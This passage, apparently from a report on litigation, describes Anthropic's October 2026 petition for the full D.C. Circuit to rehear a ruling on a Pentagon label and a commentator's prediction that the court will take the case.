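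On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had held that any such error was harmless, because Anthropic was able to respond later and Hegseth still refused to change his decision.

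The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon will need grounds to expect deliberate deception before it can use this law against a supplier, and a supplier's open refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms will not be enough.
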